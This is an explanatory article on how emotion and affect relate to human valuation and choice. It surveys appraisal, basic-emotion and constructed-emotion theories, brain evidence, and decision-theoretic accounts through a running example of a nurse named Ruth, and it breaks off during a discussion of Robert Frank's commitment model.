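# Emotion and affect in human valuation and choice

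## What emotion, affect and value mean, and how their connection is studied

Emotions are episodes such as fear, anger, grief or joy. They are usually about something, and they may combine a feeling, a bodily change, a judgement about what has happened and a readiness to act on it. Valuation is the process by which people come to treat some things as worth more than others. Psychologists, neurologists, economists and philosophers study how emotions alter choices, whether people could choose well without them, and whether caring about something is itself partly emotional.

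Researchers have no settled vocabulary for emotion. In 1981 Paul and Anne Kleinginna reviewed 92 definitions of the term and nine sceptical statements about it, and *Towards a comparative science of emotion* cites that count as a sign of how little the field agrees on. Still, a reader can follow most of the research with a few terms, and one example can illustrate them.

### Emotion, mood and feeling

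Ruth, a nurse, is deciding whether to leave her hospital ward for a job at a school. When her manager cancels her holiday, she is furious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides an emotional episode into six components, all present in Ruth's anger. She judges the cancellation unfair, her pulse quickens, the anger feels unpleasant, her jaw tightens, she wants to resign, and for an hour she can think about little else. Theories of basic emotions, appraisal and constructed emotion differ on which of these components an emotion must have.

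Ruth's judgement of unfairness is an appraisal, which is an evaluation of an event in relation to her goals, including whether it helps or harms them and who caused it. People can react to the same event with opposite emotions because they appraise it differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* describes a case similar to Ruth's, in which one worker is angry about being laid off and another is joyful.

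Feeling is the conscious side of an emotion, such as what it is like for Ruth to be angry. *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026) sets out a textbook scheme in which emotions can also occur outside awareness. Ruth might, for example, snap at a colleague before noticing that she is angry. Other researchers, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, reserve the word "emotion" for states that someone consciously experiences.

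A mood usually lasts longer than an emotion and has no clear object. Ruth, for example, has felt flat for three weeks and could not say what about. The 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual compared emotions to weather and moods to climate, but Rust points out that the American Psychological Association gives two definitions of mood, one of which describes a short-lived state.

Affect covers all states that are good or bad for the person in them, including emotions, moods, pleasure and pain. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant such a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Ruth's anger and her flat mood are both unpleasant, but the anger is high in arousal and the flat mood is low. If she resigns and feels relief, the relief will be pleasant and calm.

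The psychologist James Russell combined valence and arousal into what he called core affect, a background feeling that a person can notice at almost any moment. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, compares it to felt body temperature, which is there before anyone labels it or works out its cause. People also have trouble telling what causes their core affect. Sleep, hormones and a week of small stresses all shift it, and the person then looks for an explanation. For example, if Ruth has slept badly, she may conclude that she hates the ward.

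### Subjective value and stable preference

Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular chooser, and researchers infer it from choices. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a job on a ward and a job at a school. She turns the school down at equal pay and at £2,000 a year more, wavers at £4,000 more, and accepts at £5,000 more. The ward job is then worth about £4,000 a year more to her than the school job.

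That procedure leaves out how Ruth feels, for historical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people decide by pursuing pleasure, and they explained preferences by how much pleasure each option yields. Around the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and argued that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank things. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, without referring to mental states, but most economists did not follow him that far.

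Neuroscientists later revived the idea of value as something inside the head. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, separates two uses of the word. In formal economic theory, value is a mathematical summary of someone's pattern of preferences. In neuroscience, it is a quantity that the brain represents and that causes the choice. Sripada defends the view that this quantity serves as a common currency, a single scale on which people compare unlike goods such as money, safety and company. The scale must represent how much better one option is than another, not just their order. Sripada defines value by its role in choosing and sets aside its links to felt pleasure as complicated, so finding a value signal in the brain does not by itself show that the person has a feeling.

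A preference is comparative, as when Ruth prefers one job to another. Her preferences are stable when they are consistent with each other and they last.

The main test of fit is transitivity. If Ruth prefers the ward to the school and the school to agency work, she should prefer the ward to agency work. Suppose instead that her preferences run in a circle, so that she also prefers agency work to the ward, and that she will pay £100 for any move she prefers. She starts on the ward and pays £100 to move to the agency, another £100 to move to the school and a third £100 to return to the ward. She is now £300 poorer, and the circuit can start again. Philosophers call this the money pump, an argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Critics question its assumptions that money can combine with the other options and that Ruth will always pay something for a preferred move, however many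 she has already made.

Her preferences can be transitive even if she has no preference between some options. She doesn't have to rank jobs she would never take, and she may be unable to compare some losses, such as losing time with her children and leaving the ward patients who rely on her.

A stable preference coheres with the chooser's other preferences and persists until something relevant to it changes. If Ruth learns that the school is about to close, for example, she should reconsider. A reversal is troubling when she has no new information or reason for it, as when she wants the ward on Monday, the school on Tuesday and the ward again on Wednesday.

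### Three things "having values" can mean

When people say that Ruth has values, they may mean any of three capacities: ordering options consistently (ranking), being moved to act (motivation), or judging that something is worth caring about (evaluative judgement). Ruth could rank the school above the ward every time a friend asks her and never fill in the application. She could also judge that school nursing is admirable work and have no wish to do it.

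Ranking options requires the least of a chooser. Economists and philosophers attribute preferences to institutions as well as to individuals. A hospital's appointments committee, for example, can rank ten candidates without anyone supposing that the committee feels something. People can also judge something good without being motivated to pursue it. The philosopher Gary Watson corrected his earlier view when he wrote that judging good "has no invariable connection with motivation" (quoted in Kubala, 2017, *Valuing and Believing Valuable*).

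Kubala argues that people can also value something without believing it valuable. In Kubala's example, Rafael thinks professional football is a waste of time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, talks football with friends and is disappointed when Germany loses the final. He finds his disappointment fitting, but if asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Someone might object that Rafael really values the excitement of the tournament rather than football, which Kubala would test by seeing whether he keeps watching once it is over. The only grounds for crediting him with a hidden belief that football is worthwhile would be the emotions and actions that the belief was supposed to explain.

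Kubala challenges an influential definition by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. For Scheffler, valuing something for its own sake requires believing it is good, being susceptible to a range of emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as appropriate, and treating considerations about it as reasons to act. The definition includes evaluative judgement and motivation, and two of its four conditions concern emotion, but it doesn't require consistent ranking.

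### Influence, dependence and constitution

Arguments about emotion and values often slide between claims that need quite different support.

The weakest claim is that emotion influences choice. Ruth, still angry about her holiday, accepts the school's offer that evening. On a calmer day, she would have asked about the pension. Hardly anyone disputes this kind of influence. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Rust describes affective states as pervasively influencing motivation, attention, memory and decisions. Whether this makes people more or less rational is an open debate, according to the encyclopedia's general entry on emotion.

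A stronger claim is that good or stable choice depends on emotion, so that without it Ruth would choose worse or keep changing her mind. The best-known version is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, on which learned bodily signals mark options as good or bad before a choice. Evidence that emotion influences choice is not enough to establish this dependence. Alcohol influences driving, for example, but good driving does not depend on alcohol. Claims about good choice and stable choice also need separate evidence, because Ruth could consistently choose the worst job available.

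The third claim is that valuing partly consists in emotion. On this view, emotion is part of valuing, as flour is part of a loaf, and not only a cause of it, as the oven's heat is. If Scheffler is right, a Ruth who could feel nothing about nursing would not value it, however reliably she chose it and however well her choices turned out. No experiment on choice can refute that directly. But the claim could end up true only because of how "valuing" is defined. Someone who includes emotion in the definition still has to explain what would be missing from a person who ranked, acted and judged steadily without it, and why that matters.

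Each claim can also be true of one capacity and false of another. For example, if Ruth lost her emotions, she might still rank jobs as she did before but have no drive to apply for any of them.

### The brain regions and what the evidence can show

Six brain regions recur in this research. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies above the eyes and, according to Rolls (2025) in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, computes how rewarding something is. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe and includes the part of the OFC nearest the midline. Its activity rises with the value of the goods on offer. The anterior cingulate cortex curves around the front of the fibres that join the two hemispheres, and Rolls links it to learning which action will obtain a reward. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal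 lobe, contributes to learned reactions to threat. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain, contributes to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* cites imaging work that also ties the insula to valence. The striatum lies beneath the cortex. Its lower part tracks expected value, and its connections help turn repeated actions into habits.

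Most of what researchers know about value in the living human brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. If Ruth lay in a scanner and considered one job after another, activity in her vmPFC would probably rise with how much she wanted each. This correlation would not show whether the activity helped to cause her choice, followed from it, or reflected the extra attention she pays to jobs she likes. It also would not show that she was having an emotion, since the same region responds to food, money and consumer goods.

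If people can no longer choose consistently after damage to a brain region, something in that region, or in the fibres running through it, was necessary for consistent choice. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, reasons that choices probably rest on value signals in the OFC and vmPFC, because neurons there encode subjective value and damage there disrupts economic decisions. An ability that survives damage is just as informative. Rolls concludes that damage to the amygdala, long considered the seat of emotion, leaves most human emotional feeling hardly changed. However, injuries often extend beyond one region, and doctors have rarely tested the patient beforehand. A more serious problem for the claim that valuation depends on emotion is that damage to a region serving both may impair both at once, even if neither depends on the other.

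To show causal influence, researchers have to change something and measure the effect. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) let mice choose between juices in varying amounts, then used light to switch off a brain region called the lateral orbital area. The relative value of the juices began to shift erratically, and the mice's choices became more variable. This is good evidence that the region affects the stability of choice, but not evidence about what the mice felt. Other experiments change emotion instead, for instance by making people sad and then offering them risky gambles. These test the influence of emotion directly, provided the procedure doesn't also tire or distract people.

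Only self-report gives direct access to feeling. A researcher can ask Ruth to rate how upset she is from 1 to 5, but cannot check her answer against an independent standard, as in a memory test. Bodily measures do not provide such a standard. The skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance from sweating, indicates arousal but not whether Ruth is frightened or thrilled. Some neurological patients laugh without feeling happy or cry without feeling sad. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people forget, give the answer they think the researcher wants, or name the wrong cause.

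Infants and animals cannot report what they feel, so some researchers would call a rat's freezing "threat-related freezing" rather than fear. They worry that drugs aimed at the freezing circuit will do little for the fear that people with post-traumatic stress disorder feel. Others reply that nobody holds research on animal memory to such a strict standard. Rust describes a compromise in which researchers start from human reports and state which behaviour, brain activity or bodily change they expect to accompany a given feeling, so that others can test the link.

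## Basic emotions, appraisal and constructed emotion: three theories of what an emotion is

Psychologists have three main theories of what anger is, and the facial or bodily changes a researcher should expect in an angry person depend on which is right. Basic emotion theorists think Ruth's anger at her cancelled holiday is an inherited reaction that she shares with people everywhere. Appraisal theorists think it results from the way she evaluates the cancellation. Constructionists think her brain makes the anger on the spot, using what she has learned about anger and about her own body.

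### Basic emotions as inherited programs

In 1872 Charles Darwin argued that people inherit many of their emotional expressions and share some of them with other animals. He paid less attention to how emotions feel than to how they look and what purpose they serve, as *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* points out. In the 1960s the psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed that people inherit a small set of affect programs, each a stored set of instructions for a coordinated reaction. Paul Ekman, whom Tomkins influenced, developed the best-known version of this theory, largely from evidence about facial expressions.

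An emotion starts when something happens that resembles a recurring problem from human evolution, such as a threat, a loss or a rival standing in the way. A fast, automatic process detects the resemblance, often before the person has time to think, and sets off a single program that changes the face, voice, heart rate, muscles and attention together. When Ruth reads her manager's message, for example, her brows lower, her lips tighten and her pulse rises within a second or two, and she feels angry. The program is inherited, but learning affects what sets it off and how much of the response people show. Ruth had to learn what a cancelled holiday means, and she has also learned not to scowl at her manager, a habit of the kind Ekman called a display rule.

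According to van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, an emotion is basic if it has a distinctive universal signal, a distinctive physiology and a dedicated function. They report a consensus among theorists on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. More complex emotions are thought to develop from these. The full lists still vary, and *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* cites some with as few as two emotions and others with as many as ten.

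The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp studied animal brains instead of human faces and proposed seven emotional systems, which Panksepp wrote in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. When researchers stimulate the SEEKING circuit directly, animals start to search and explore. When they stimulate certain areas beneath the cortex, animals cry like young separated from their mothers, and some drugs ease or worsen that distress. When Panksepp tickled rats, they gave high-pitched calls, and tickling certain parts of the body produced stronger calls. Rats make the same calls when they play, and make fewer of them under stress. Ekman's list includes disgust and surprise but Panksepp's includes neither, so their research supports the general idea of inherited emotions better than it supports any one list.

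Comparisons between species show a similar pattern. In one experiment that van Heijst and colleagues describe, researchers gave human infants and 11 other primate species plain water and sweet, sour and bitter fluids. All of them made nearly the same facial movements in response to sweet and bitter tastes. This is strong evidence that some affective reactions are inherited, but liking or disliking a taste is very different from feeling grief or anger. Great apes also make facial expressions that resemble human fear, smiling and laughter, but researchers have found no clear equivalents for anger, surprise or sadness.

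Basic emotion theorists have since relaxed the theory. They now allow culture and development to vary each emotion around an inherited core, study voices and posture as well as faces, and no longer look for a single brain region for each emotion. Van Heijst and colleagues report that no single pattern of autonomic activity (involuntary changes in, for example, heart rate and sweating) fits anger in general. Studies have found patterns for narrower kinds, such as anger that makes people withdraw and anger in self-defence. Claiming patterns only for these subtypes is a substantial concession. A researcher who can name new subtypes after seeing the data will nearly always find a pattern somewhere, so the looser theory is testable only if its supporters specify the subtypes first.

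*Music Communicates Affects* raises a different problem, which is that emotions have parts in common. Anger, sadness and disgust are all unpleasant, and anger and fear both involve seeing something as an obstacle to one's goals. These shared parts may be more basic than the emotions.

### Appraisal

Magda Arnold brought the term "appraisal" into modern psychology in 1960, and Richard Lazarus then divided appraisal into two kinds. In primary appraisal, people judge whether something they care about is at stake, and in secondary appraisal they judge what they can do about it.

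Klaus Scherer worked out the most detailed version, the component process model. As the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* describes it, a person runs through four groups of checks:

- Relevance: is the event new, is it pleasant or unpleasant, and does it bear on the person's goals?
- Implications: who or what caused it, what is likely to follow, does it help or hinder the person's goals, and how urgent is it?
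- Coping potential: can anyone control the event, does this person have the power to do so, and could they adjust to it if not?
- Normative significance: does it fit the person's own standards and those of their society?

The checks run in this order, although the result of one can alter another, and the emotion grows stronger as they proceed. Most of this happens quickly and without deliberation. Ruth registers that the message is unexpected and unwelcome, that her manager is responsible, that she can do little about it, and that people shouldn't go back on their word. As a result, she becomes angry. If a burst pipe had closed the airport instead, she would have nobody to blame and would probably be sad. If she had forgotten to submit her leave form, she might feel guilty towards the friend who was coming with her.

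Most appraisal theorists think the evaluation sets off the rest of the emotion. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, treat appraisals as descriptions of how a person experiences a situation. On their view, blaming the manager is one feature of Ruth's anger and need not have come before it. The disagreement is hard to settle by asking people, because someone who is already angry may look for someone to blame, and someone who says "I'm angry" has more or less said that somebody is to blame.

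### From rules to numbers

In 1988 Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins turned appraisal into a set of rules, now known as the OCC model. In this model, people react to events according to their goals, to actions according to their standards and to objects according to their tastes. The rules define each emotion in terms of these reactions. Fear is displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event. Relief is pleasure when such an event fails to happen. Anger combines displeasure at an undesirable event with disapproval of the person whose action caused it.

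The OCC definitions are precise enough to program. Gratch and Marsella (2004) built a general computational model of appraisal and of coping, which is what people do in response to an appraisal. In *EMA* (short for "emotion and adaptation"), Marsella and Gratch (2009) used the model to explain why some emotional reactions are instant and others take hours. Other researchers had proposed two kinds of appraisal, one fast and one deliberate. Marsella and Gratch think there is only one kind, which is always automatic. It evaluates the person's current picture of their situation, and some reactions are slow because the reasoning that changes this picture takes time.

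In Ruth's case, the event is the cancellation of her leave, which has a desirability of −8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Likelihood and the manager's blame each range from 0 to 1. Blame depends on whether the manager caused the cancellation, foresaw its effects and had a choice. Under a common rule, the strength of fear is the absolute value of desirability multiplied by likelihood. In this example, the strength of anger once the event has happened is the same absolute value multiplied by blame. This is a simplification, since Ortony, Clore and Collins say only that anger is stronger when the event is more undesirable and the person is more to blame.

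| What Ruth learns | Desirability | Likelihood | Manager's blame | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: a colleague is off sick | −8 | 0.5 | – | Fear: 8 × 0.5 = 4 |
| Wednesday: another colleague resigns | −8 | 0.75 | – | Fear: 8 × 0.75 = 6 |
| Friday, if the leave goes ahead | −8 | 0 | – | Relief: 6, the fear that has gone |
| Friday, if the manager cancels it to give a friend the week off | −8 | 1 | 0.75 | Anger: 8 × 0.75 = 6 |
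| Saturday, if it turns out that the hospital's director ordered the cancellation | −8 | 1 | 0.25 | Anger at the manager: 8 × 0.25 = 2 |

Only Ruth's information changes from row to row; her appraisal process stays the same. By Saturday she is much less angry with her manager, although she has still lost her holiday and may now be angry with the director. Coping then changes the inputs to her appraisal. She could appeal against the decision, which would make her less likely to lose the week, or tell herself that the forecast was for rain. If telling herself this halved the desirability to −4, her anger on Friday would fall from 6 to 3.

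The model can't produce any emotion without the −8. EMA and the OCC rules take a person's goals and preferences as given and derive emotions from them, so in these models preferences come first and could exist in someone who had no emotions. This doesn't show that human preferences work the same way. Perhaps Ruth cares about holidays because of how earlier ones felt, and a model that starts with the −8 leaves out that history.

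### Predicting emotions on a game show

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a richer model that infers a person's preferences from their actions. They used the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players, Arthur and Bella, talk in front of an audience and then secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money, say $100,000. If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal, but real contestants split about half the time.

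The model first infers what Arthur wants from what he chose. It treats him as someone who usually picks the option with the higher expected utility:

Expected utility of a choice = the sum, over Bella's two possible choices, of *p* × [*w*₁ × v(money − money expected) − *w*₂ × v(lead over Bella) − *w*₃ × v(deficit to Bella)]

Here *p* is the probability Arthur assigns to each of Bella's choices. The weights, between 0 and 1, represent how much he cares about money, not taking more than his share and not ending up behind. The function v is roughly logarithmic, so an extra $1,000 matters less in a large pot than in a small one. Three more terms cover Arthur's reputation, meaning what he wants the audience to think of his motives.

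The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer a player's weights from their choice. Suppose that half of all players care strongly about fairness, and that they split 80% of the time while everyone else splits 20% of the time. An observer who sees Arthur split should raise the probability that he cares strongly about fairness from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Houlihan and colleagues make this inference for all the weights at once.

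Next, the model compares the outcome with these inferred preferences in four ways. It calculates how much utility Arthur got, how far that differed from what he expected, how he would have done if he had chosen differently, and how he would have done if Bella had. Applying these comparisons to money, fairness and reputation, and adding a measure of how surprising Bella's choice was, gives 19 appraisals. Finally, the model converts the appraisals into predictions for 20 emotions, using weights learned from the judgements of 554 observers. Predicted envy, for example, rises when Arthur is further behind Bella than he expected and would have been less far behind if she had split.

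Houlihan and colleagues tested the model on 1,512 new observers, who also saw some information about individual players. Its agreement with their predictions was 0.854 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Money alone could not explain the observers' predictions. When Bella steals, Arthur gets nothing whatever he did, but observers expected more envy and contempt if he had split and more guilt if he had also tried to steal. They also expected a software engineer who split and lost everything to feel more envy than a city councillor in the same position. The model made the same prediction because it inferred that the engineer cared more about not getting less than the other player.

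This is good evidence that people think about other people's emotions in terms of appraisals, but not that emotions arise that way. Houlihan and colleagues did not ask any contestants how they felt, and they note that people's predictions about emotion are sometimes systematically wrong. They also cite an earlier study, with a more modest result, of emotions that people reported having had themselves. Given ratings of 25 appraisals for each of 6,000 real events, a statistical classifier picked the reported emotion out of 14 options for 51% of the events. Random guessing would get about 7%, so appraisals carry a lot of information about which emotion someone reports, though they leave about half of the cases unexplained.

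### Constructed emotion

Constructionists draw on two older ideas. William James and Carl Lange proposed that emotions are feelings of bodily change, and Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that people interpret general arousal according to their circumstances. Social constructionists had already traced emotions to social roles and shared beliefs when Russell's 2003 paper introduced a psychological version. In this version, core affect shifts and the person attributes the shift to something. The whole episode counts as anger if it resembles that person's idea of typical anger closely enough, and no inherited anger program is involved.

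Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion begins with allostasis, the process by which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares to meet them before they arise. To do this, the brain uses past experience to predict what is about to happen inside and outside the body, and what to do about it. It then compares its predictions with incoming signals. According to *Understanding Emotions*, once the brain has reduced the mismatch, called prediction error, the prediction becomes what the person perceives or experiences. When the prediction draws on an emotion concept, the experience is an emotion.

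As Ruth opens the message, her brain draws on earlier messages from this manager to predict an argument and prepare her for it, so her pulse starts to rise before she has finished reading. The words fit the prediction, and she experiences the whole episode as anger. If she had just run up four flights of stairs, her brain could have interpreted the same pulse as exertion.

In the theory of constructed emotion, an emotion concept is a grouping of past experiences that served a similar purpose. Barrett and Lida distinguish an instance, such as Ruth's anger on Friday, from a category, such as anger. They compare emotion categories to categories like food and weeds, whose members need not look alike. A dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet, depending on what a person wants it for. Similarly, Ruth might shout at one person who has wronged her, be icily polite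 to another and cry in front of a third. All three can be instances of anger without sharing an expression or pulse rate.

The role of core affect in the theory has changed. In Barrett's 2006 version, people made emotions by categorising their affective feelings. Barrett and Lida now reject that view. They think the brain computes valence and arousal while it is making sense of the situation, so unpleasantness is a feature of Ruth's anger rather than something the anger is made from.

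Some of the theory's claims have little direct support so far. Barrett argues that words play a large part in how children acquire emotion concepts, but van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the theory with infants. They also describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving the adults the names as feedback did not help them learn. This result fits poorly with the theory, although adults, unlike infants, already have thousands of words and concepts to learn with.

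Rolls objects that Barrett relies too heavily on interoception and does not base the theory on rewards and punishers. He defines an emotion as a state, produced by a reward or punisher, that gives an animal a goal to act on. The objection matters for the study of valuation because Rolls's account begins with something good or bad for the animal, while Barrett has to explain how regulating the body's energy could lead Ruth to care about fairness or a week in Portugal.

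### The 2025 exchange

Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with the theory of constructed emotion. They used a scheme from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 distinguished four questions about any trait: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. They argued that basic emotion theorists mostly ask how emotions evolved, while constructionists ask how they work. Both camps largely agree that emotions are good for guiding action that helps an animal survive and do well.

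They then proposed that basic emotion theory explains emotions, while Barrett's theory explains feelings. Following Damasio, they defined an emotion as a bodily response that promotes survival and is triggered by an external event, and a feeling as the mental representation of the physiological changes during that response. Basic emotion theory would therefore explain Ruth's racing pulse, and Barrett's theory would explain her experience of anger.

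Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected the offer in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*. They argued that dividing emotion into objective physical states and subjective feelings rests on three misleading simplifications and fundamentally misrepresents their theory. They also think the theories cannot be reconciled, because the theories start from incompatible assumptions and must be evaluated with different methods.

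Barrett and colleagues are right on the main point. Their theory explains both Ruth's pulse and her experience by the way her brain regulates her body and prepares it to act. It also implies that anger does not consist of any one bodily response. If that is correct, basic emotion theorists have no set of distinct bodily emotions to explain, and a new definition cannot supply one. Van Heijst and colleagues had acknowledged that the theory also accounts for physiological states, and that Barrett opposed calling it a theory of feeling.

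In their reply, *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) declined to argue over which theory is correct and kept their definitions. Their most useful suggestion is to study small pieces of behaviour instead of whole emotions. For example, drawing back the lips and the corners of the mouth seems to work as a gesture of submission or appeasement in aggressive encounters across primate species, including humans. A smile could have that inherited function in one setting and still accompany many different feelings in others. Basic emotion theorists and constructionists could both accept such a finding, but it would not show whether anger is an inherited kind of response.

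### Predictions about faces, bodies and brains

If basic emotions are inherited programs, they should leave consistent, measurable traces, whereas constructed emotions should vary from one situation to the next. Appraisal theorists expect the traces to follow a person's separate evaluations of the situation.

| | Basic emotion theory | Appraisal theory | Theory of constructed emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
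| Faces | A characteristic expression, or a family of similar ones, for each basic emotion in every culture | Separate movements for separate appraisals, such as raised brows for novelty and a frown for an obstacle | Movements that vary with the situation, with no expression that reliably marks one emotion |
| Bodies | A distinctive pattern for each emotion or, in looser versions, for each subtype | Changes that depend on matters such as urgency and the ability to cope, so that two angry people may differ | Whatever prepares the person for action in that situation, so that variety within anger is normal |
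| Brains | An inherited circuit for each emotion or, in looser versions, a distributed pattern | Systems that evaluate relevance, cause and control, in different combinations | General-purpose networks that also serve memory, perception and control of the body |

The theories also differ on how people read faces. In traditional basic emotion theory, a facial expression is a signal that others can read directly. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* gives the example of a child who sees a parent look happily at Brussels sprouts and concludes that the parent likes them. Constructionists expect people to guess what someone feels from everything available, including the setting. Barrett's best-known illustration, which also appears in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up photograph of a woman whose face can seem to show rage or pain. The full picture shows the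 tennis player Serena Williams in triumph, just after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. One photograph cannot show how often faces mislead. Newer versions of basic emotion theory also allow for context, while still treating typical expressions as signals of particular emotions.

The disagreement about bodily responses affects how researchers should measure emotion. If each emotion had its own bodily pattern, a good enough recording could correct a mistaken self-report. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* draws on Barrett's theory to argue that researchers should instead give self-reports priority. If people can feel the same emotion with very different bodily responses, a mismatch between Ruth's skin conductance and her own account is no reason to doubt her account.

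Bonar and Lindquist, in *The Brain and Emotion*, write that a dedicated fear circuit in the brain would have to be active in every instance of fear and specific to fear. A circuit that met both conditions, whether people were afraid of heights, exams or dogs, would be strong evidence against Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. Different patterns of activity for heights and exams would count against the original basic emotion theory, but supporters of its looser version could treat them as two subtypes of fear. To distinguish that version from Barrett's theory, researchers would have to say in advance which situations belong to the same subtype, then check whether each subtype's pattern recurs in new people and settings.

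## Accounts of emotions as solutions to decision problems

Whatever emotions consist of, they may help people make decisions. People can't pursue all their goals at once, don't know what will happen next, and often have to act before they have finished thinking. Several researchers have proposed that emotions solve particular problems of this kind. If they are right, someone without emotions would have to solve those problems in another way or make worse choices.

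### Interrupting and switching goals

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, assumed that people can attend to only a few things at a time and so have to pursue their goals in turn. Doing so mostly requires no emotion. A person works on one goal until they have achieved it, done well enough, run out of time or run out of ideas, and then starts on the next. This procedure fails when a goal can't wait, such as when a clinician is filling in a drug chart and a patient behind her stops breathing.

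Simon therefore added an interrupt mechanism, which he identified with emotion. It monitors for urgent events while a person pursues a goal, and sets that goal aside when one occurs, such as a loud noise, severe hunger or an alarming memory. The theory also predicts that emotion should fade with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but a practised one can ride and talk, and shows less emotion. Simon conceded that the theory probably doesn't explain why music moves people, since that need not involve any interruption.

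On this account, a person could weigh many goals against each other without emotion, and would need it only when one goal required immediate attention.

But emotions often outlast the interruption. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, explained this by distinguishing two kinds of signal within the mind. Some signals have content, such as the news that Ruth's leave is off. Others have no content and spread through the whole system, much as hormones do, putting it into one of five modes. A mode turns some processes on and others off without waiting for conscious reasoning, and it lasts until the person has dealt with the new priority or given up on it.

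Each mode starts when a plan begins to go better or worse. Happiness keeps a plan going while its steps succeed. Sadness follows the failure of a major plan, and the person does nothing or looks for a new plan. When something frustrates a plan that is still active, anger makes the person try harder or attack. Anxiety is a response to danger, and disgust is a response to something that tastes wrong.

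Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, think that emotions coordinate many processes besides goals. In their main example, someone alone at night suspects that a predator is following. The person hears faint rustling that they would normally miss, stops feeling hungry, sees a tree as a hiding place and tries to remember where other people are. Blood leaves the gut. The person also reacts on less evidence, which causes more false alarms but can still be worthwhile. If being caught is a hundred times as bad as a needless sprint, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100.

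Tooby and Cosmides call an emotion a bet on the response that had the best average results for human ancestors. That response can work badly now. They argue that jealousy may have driven off rivals often enough to spread, but a jealous man who attacks a rival today may go to prison. So even if their theory is correct, it doesn't show that emotions lead people to choose well by their own standards.

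### Rewards and punishers

In Rolls's account, emotion has a function even when nothing is urgent. He defines a reward as anything an animal will work for and a punisher as anything it will escape or avoid. He estimates that genes specify about a hundred of these, including sweet tastes and pain, and animals learn others by association. The emotion depends on what happens to the reward or punisher. Receiving a reward brings pleasure, and the end of a punisher brings relief. Losing an expected reward brings anger if the animal can do something about it and sadness if it can't.

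Learning has two stages. An animal first learns that the sight of a fruit goes with a sweet taste, so that the sight alone produces an emotional state. It then learns which action gets the fruit. Because the emotional state represents a goal rather than a fixed movement, the animal can climb to the fruit, reach for it or shake the branch.

Researchers can test whether an animal is still working towards a goal by feeding it until it is full. If it immediately stops working for that food, the food's value was guiding it. If it carries on, the action has become a habit, and Rolls thinks habits involve little emotion. His view matters for the claim that stable choice depends on emotion, because habits are among the most stable behaviours.

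Rolls's theory appears to show that valuing requires emotion largely because of how he defines emotion. If every state that is produced by a reward and guides an action is an emotion, then any animal that pursues goals has emotions. Someone who doubts that a mild preference for tea is an emotion could accept everything Rolls says about learning and call the state a value signal instead.

### Anger as a commitment

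The economist Robert Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that people dealing with one another sometimes gain by binding themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's later book as arguing that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain from it, and that anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

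One of Frank's examples, described in the magazine Prospect, is a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. Suing would cost the farmer more than the damage. Suppose the cattle eat £1,000 of wheat and the neighbour saves £500 on feed. If the farmer sues, he recovers the £1,000 but pays £1,500 in legal fees, while the neighbour pays the £1,000 plus £1,000 in fees.

| | Farmer | Neighbour |
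|---|---|---|
| Neighbour keeps the cattle in | 0 | 0 |
| Cattle stray, farmer does nothing | −£1,000 | +£500 |
| Cattle stray, farmer sues | −£1,500 | −£1,500 |

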